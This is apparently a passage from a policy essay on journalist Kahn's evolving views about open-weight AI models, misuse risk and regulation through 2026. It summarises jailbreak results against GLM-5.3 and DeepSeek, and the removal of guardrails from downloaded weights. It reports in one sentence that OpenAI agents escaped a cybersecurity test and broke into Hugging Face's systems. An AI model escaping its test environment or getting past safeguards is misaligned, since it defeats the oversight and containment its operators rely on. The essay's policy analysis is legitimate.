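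Anthropic published its own analysis after the weights were public. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release had significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but added that defenders could use the model too.

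Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so this conclusion suits its business. The comparison also doesn't separate Z.ai's choice to give the model weak guardrails from its release of the weights, which would have let users remove even strong guardrails. Better guardrails would still have stopped some casual misuse and lowered the 64–100% figure.

The change since 2024 matters more to Kahn's argument than the exact percentages. He warned about malicious code when the leading open model could not complete an attack in Meta's tests. Two years later, according to Fasano and colleagues, an open model could build a working attack from start to finish on its own.

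### Harm so far

A model's ability to build an attack in a test does not show that criminals are using it successfully. The clearest harm Casper and colleagues document comes from image generators, which Kahn's paragraph on Llama did not cover. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People also share language models that they have fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but the existence of such a model is weak evidence of how much damage it has done.

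Criminals misuse closed models as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and other purposes. Nobody can monitor people who run downloaded weights for such misuse, so a count of known cases would make open models look safer than they are.

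Warnings about GLM-5.3 were mostly about future harm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the model's launch page when he warned of a significant acceleration in cyber threats. A few weeks earlier, agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, had already escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn of 2026 that fears about the misuse of open weights were exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, the model Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability, yet more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out there was little public evidence of a change. Lambert thought that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He expected more incidents as existing trends accelerated, but no sudden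 jump in risk.

"Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, came next, followed by a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how companies maintain software, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for it.

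The disclosures do not by themselves show that open models caused harm. Defenders also search for vulnerabilities, and organisations given early access to Mythos by Anthropic found more than 10,000 in critical software. A rise in disclosures could mean that attackers have more flaws to exploit, that defenders are fixing more of them, or both.

Lambert also pointed out that an attacker still has a lot to do after finding a flaw. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. That is a serious capability for a model anyone can download, but a criminal would still have to put the page online and get people to visit it before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw and users installed the update.

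## Did Kahn want open-weight frontier models restricted?

Kahn does not seem to have called for a law against publishing the weights of powerful models, or to have argued that governments should leave such releases alone. He became more worried about open models between 2023 and 2026, but the remedies he recommended were slower adoption of AI by businesses, more work on defences and, in general terms, regulation. He came closest to taking a side in autumn 2024, when he defended a Californian safety bill that worried developers of open models.

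### 2023: advice to businesses

In *Researchers find a way to easily bypass guardrails on OpenAI's ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) responded to the Carnegie Mellon attack by suggesting that it might be time to slow the integration of generative AI into commercial products until developers understood its vulnerabilities. He was especially wary of agents, which carry out tasks for a user, because someone who hijacked one could cause "financial or even physical harm", not just generate offensive text. His suggestion also applied to closed models and would not have stopped Meta from publishing Llama 2.

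In the same column he reported "some evidence" that the US government was leaning towards requiring companies to keep their weights private, but he did not say what the evidence was. He may have been thinking of the White House pledges, which he had written about three days earlier, but those were voluntary and covered only unreleased weights. He also did not say whether he wanted such a requirement. He argued that businesses would avoid open models even without one.

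The government did not adopt the rule Kahn expected. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public on open-weight models, and the following July the department advised against restricting them for the time being.

### 2024: the book and the Californian bill

*Mastering AI* came out that same month. On the day the book was published, Kahn (2024) wrote in *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* that AI needed vigilant regulation and that the lack of it "should scare us." The dangers he listed included fraud, cybercrime and misinformation, which open models make harder to police. He also listed the concentration of corporate power, which supporters of open models hope to reduce.

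Kahn picked out several measures from the book. He wanted people to keep the central role in high-stakes decisions such as policing and lending, and researchers to test how well people perform when they work with AI. He also suggested a targeted robot tax to encourage companies to help workers with AI instead of replacing them. None of these measures concerns who may publish a model or under what licence. Kirkus Reviews thought the book was weakest on how to devise such solutions and put them into practice.

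In his Llama 3.1 column, Kahn gave warnings but did not ask Meta to hold back the weights or a regulator to step in.

Kahn discussed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI that Governor Gavin Newsom had recently vetoed, on a podcast from the software company Alation. He said that many of the bill's provisions would take effect only after an incident that caused more than $500 million in damage, and that smaller models fell below its size threshold. He called it "not a bad piece of legislation" and "sort of a step in the right direction."

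According to Kahn, the bill would not have banned open weights, but the threat of liability might have discouraged developers from publishing them. He said developers feared they could test a model, add guardrails and still face criminal charges over what a stranger did with a modified copy. He did not say whether the bill should have exempted them.

He was clearer about companies that fine-tune someone else's model. He was not sure it was fair to hold them liable if the fault lay in the original training. That principle is hard to apply when a bank fine-tunes Llama for a harmless purpose and accidentally weakens its guardrails, because both companies' training contributed to the result. Kahn did not say how a court should divide the blame.

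The only thing Kahn called "really unreasonable" about the bill was that California was acting alone. He wanted one federal law instead of fifty state laws. He also approved of the risk-based approach in the European Union's AI Act, which he said places many duties on the company that deploys a system. Such rules can bind a hospital that uses Llama, but they do little to stop an anonymous fraudster. Kahn accepted that very general models need some rules of their own, but he did not say whether those rules should limit publication.

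### The DeepSeek column

Kahn's column of 4 February 2025 began with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When someone on Reddit asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing open models, Altman replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on the question. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not OpenAI's highest priority.

Kahn thought DeepSeek had shifted the advantage towards open models, partly by narrowing their performance gap with closed ones. For much of 2023, many technology chiefs believed they had to pay for closed models to get what they needed. Llama 3 weakened that belief for ordinary language models, and DeepSeek's R1 did the same for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

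Many companies had also found that business tasks went best when several models worked together, and paying a closed developer for each step could quickly become expensive. Open models offered more control at a potentially lower cost.

Kahn concluded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would struggle to keep their share of the market for models, and that they might have to give the models away and sell applications built on top, as open-source software companies traditionally do. Despite OpenAI's open-weight release that August, both it and Anthropic were still selling access to closed frontier models in late 2026.

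In the second half of the column, Kahn wrote that open-weight models "remain fundamentally less secure" than closed ones. He cited a study in which researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco tried 50 common jailbreaking techniques on DeepSeek's chatbot and found that all of them worked. He feared that companies were building these vulnerabilities into their own systems, and that criminals could use the model for malware, phishing or perhaps even a terrorist plot.

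The study supports a warning about DeepSeek better than a claim about open models in general. According to Kahn, the researchers attacked the chatbot with prompts, which anyone can also send to a closed model. They found that DeepSeek's guardrails were weak. The Carnegie Mellon attack is better evidence that openness creates a security problem, because its inventors used the weights themselves to develop it.

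His other security concern was China. DeepSeek had built its models despite American limits on exporting advanced chips, and some critics took this as proof that the limits did not work. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued that the limits were more necessary than ever, because having fewer good chips would still make it harder for China to develop and run strong models. Kahn presented both views without choosing between them. Limits on chips do not stop anyone from publishing a finished model.

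Kahn did recommend putting more money and effort into defending open models. He suggested that Anthropic's classifiers might be one way to do this, though he noted that nobody yet knew how well they would work on open-weight models. Whoever hosts an open model decides whether to run the classifiers, so the proposal helps with Kahn's worry about business customers but does very little about malware or terrorism.

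He ended by asking whether Altman was willing to risk "recklessly helping to bring about the end of history" to make OpenAI more popular with developers. This is Kahn's harshest language on the subject, and it suggests he wanted OpenAI to hesitate. But he was challenging one executive about what his company might choose to publish. In the same newsletter, he reported that Meta had "belatedly" joined other developers in adopting a safety framework, under which it might withhold models it judged too dangerous. Kahn did not discuss a legal ban, and someone who wants companies to take this kind of care could still oppose one.

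### July 2026: "a real dilemma"

By November 2025 Kahn was saying the United States needed to do far more to produce its own open frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to stop their release altogether. His column of 2 July 2026 was gloomier.

It began with the export controls that had led Anthropic to disable its closed models Mythos and Fable. The controls barred use by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. In theory, Americans could have kept using the models.

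Kahn complained that the United States was running "essentially a licensing regime" for frontier models while denying it, and that officials were apparently making up opaque rules as they went along. He objected to how the government made its rules, but did not say it should have none. He also reported that the government and the leading AI companies were working on voluntary cybersecurity standards that would let a developer reasonably expect officials not to object to a release.

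Neither licences nor voluntary standards of this kind would do much about a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. Kahn wrote that open models left governments with "a real dilemma". He said researchers had shown that an attacker with the weights can always get past trained-in guardrails. He expected an open model to be able to turn vulnerabilities into working attacks on its own within "a matter of months", and concluded that "we are almost certainly heading for trouble". GLM-5.3 had that ability later that year.

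He then described Altman's proposal for an American-led system of international rules, in which countries would accept shared standards in exchange for access to the technology. Altman had suggested starting with the G7 group of rich democracies, and Kahn said it was unclear whether China would take part. Without China, the rules would have a large gap, since by Kahn's account the most capable open models were all Chinese. He saw momentum towards regulation but doubted that it would arrive in time. He seems to have wanted some kind of regulation, but he did not say what it should require of anyone who publishes weights.

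### Monitoring open models before restricting them

The Commerce Department had offered one answer to this dilemma two years earlier in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which resulted from Biden's order. NTIA, the department's agency for telecommunications policy, received 332 public comments and concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, compelling developers to submit to audits if appropriate, and to set thresholds in advance. The government could then restrict access to models if the risks grew.

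The best argument for this approach comes from NTIA's recommendation to track how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. If a closed model develops a dangerous skill first, officials can study it and warn defenders before anyone can download a model with the same skill. The British government's tests of cyber skills suggest that this warning period exists but has become shorter.

The main weakness, which NTIA itself identified, is that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer has released the model and can no longer recall it. A warning period is also less useful when the next release will come from a Beijing company that the American government does not regulate.

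### The industry letter and the demand for strong evidence

Three weeks after Kahn's column, more than 200 organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not. The signatories asked policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a legitimate technique.

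Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud hosting and would profit from wider use of open models, but their best argument is about security and does not depend on who makes it. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. The Mythos episode helps their case, because no government can withhold a model that defenders have already downloaded. Kahn wrote that defenders had been eager to use Mythos to find and fix flaws, and for two weeks the American government kept it from them.

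The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They do not address timing. Attackers and defenders get a published model at the same time, but defenders have to write fixes and persuade users to install them, while an attacker may need only one unpatched computer.

The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". There is a good case for demanding strong evidence, because a restriction is certain to deprive companies of cheap models they can control and researchers of the chance to examine them. If the government had blocked Llama 3.1, it would have given up these benefits to prevent a danger that Meta could not detect in its tests with volunteers.

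Demonstrated harm is a stricter condition than strong evidence. If an open model helped someone start an epidemic, the harm would be demonstrated only after the epidemic had begun, and the model would still be in circulation. A government could instead act on test results, for example when they show that a model can build working cyberattacks without help. NTIA's thresholds allow for this. The signatories do not say what evidence would make a restriction no longer premature, and much of the disagreement is about that question.

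### Releasing models in stages

Tiered release is a compromise between publishing the weights immediately and never publishing them. NTIA describes versions in which vetted researchers get the weights before the public, or a developer releases parts of a system gradually so that problems can be found. Thinking Machines Lab has proposed something similar, and Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3.

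This gives defenders a head start while keeping the benefits of eventual openness. But it only delays the irreversible step, and early access can fail, as it did when the first LLaMA leaked. NTIA notes that research into a model's effects on society can take months and sometimes years, and in that time a competitor may publish an equally capable model.

### Chinese models

By the summer of 2026 the best open models came from China, so the American government could not control their release, but it could forbid American companies to use them. Kahn treated a ban as a business risk and did not say whether he favoured one. He wrote that a company running a Chinese model on its own infrastructure can keep its data from reaching China, but might still damage its reputation or have to stop using the model if the government intervened.

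Dependence on Chinese models is perhaps the best reason for a ban, because the Chinese government could cut off the supply of new ones. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings from policy analysts that the government might soon change its rules as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier.

However, a ban would mostly affect people who obey it. Criminals would keep using Chinese models, while American companies would lose cheap tools and their security teams could no longer defend themselves with the same models. The potential loss shrank in October, when Meta published Muse Spark Open and gave companies a stronger American alternative.

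Enforcement would also be uneven. NTIA points out that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests have a better chance of working. A government could therefore press Amazon or Microsoft to stop hosting a Chinese model, but it would have much less success with individual copies. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

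The American government had not settled on a plan by August 2026. R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* quotes Adam Thierer, an analyst at the institute, calling the situation "the worst of all worlds", with arbitrary, ad hoc governance and a dysfunctional Congress. Kahn had made much the same complaint about improvised rules a month earlier.
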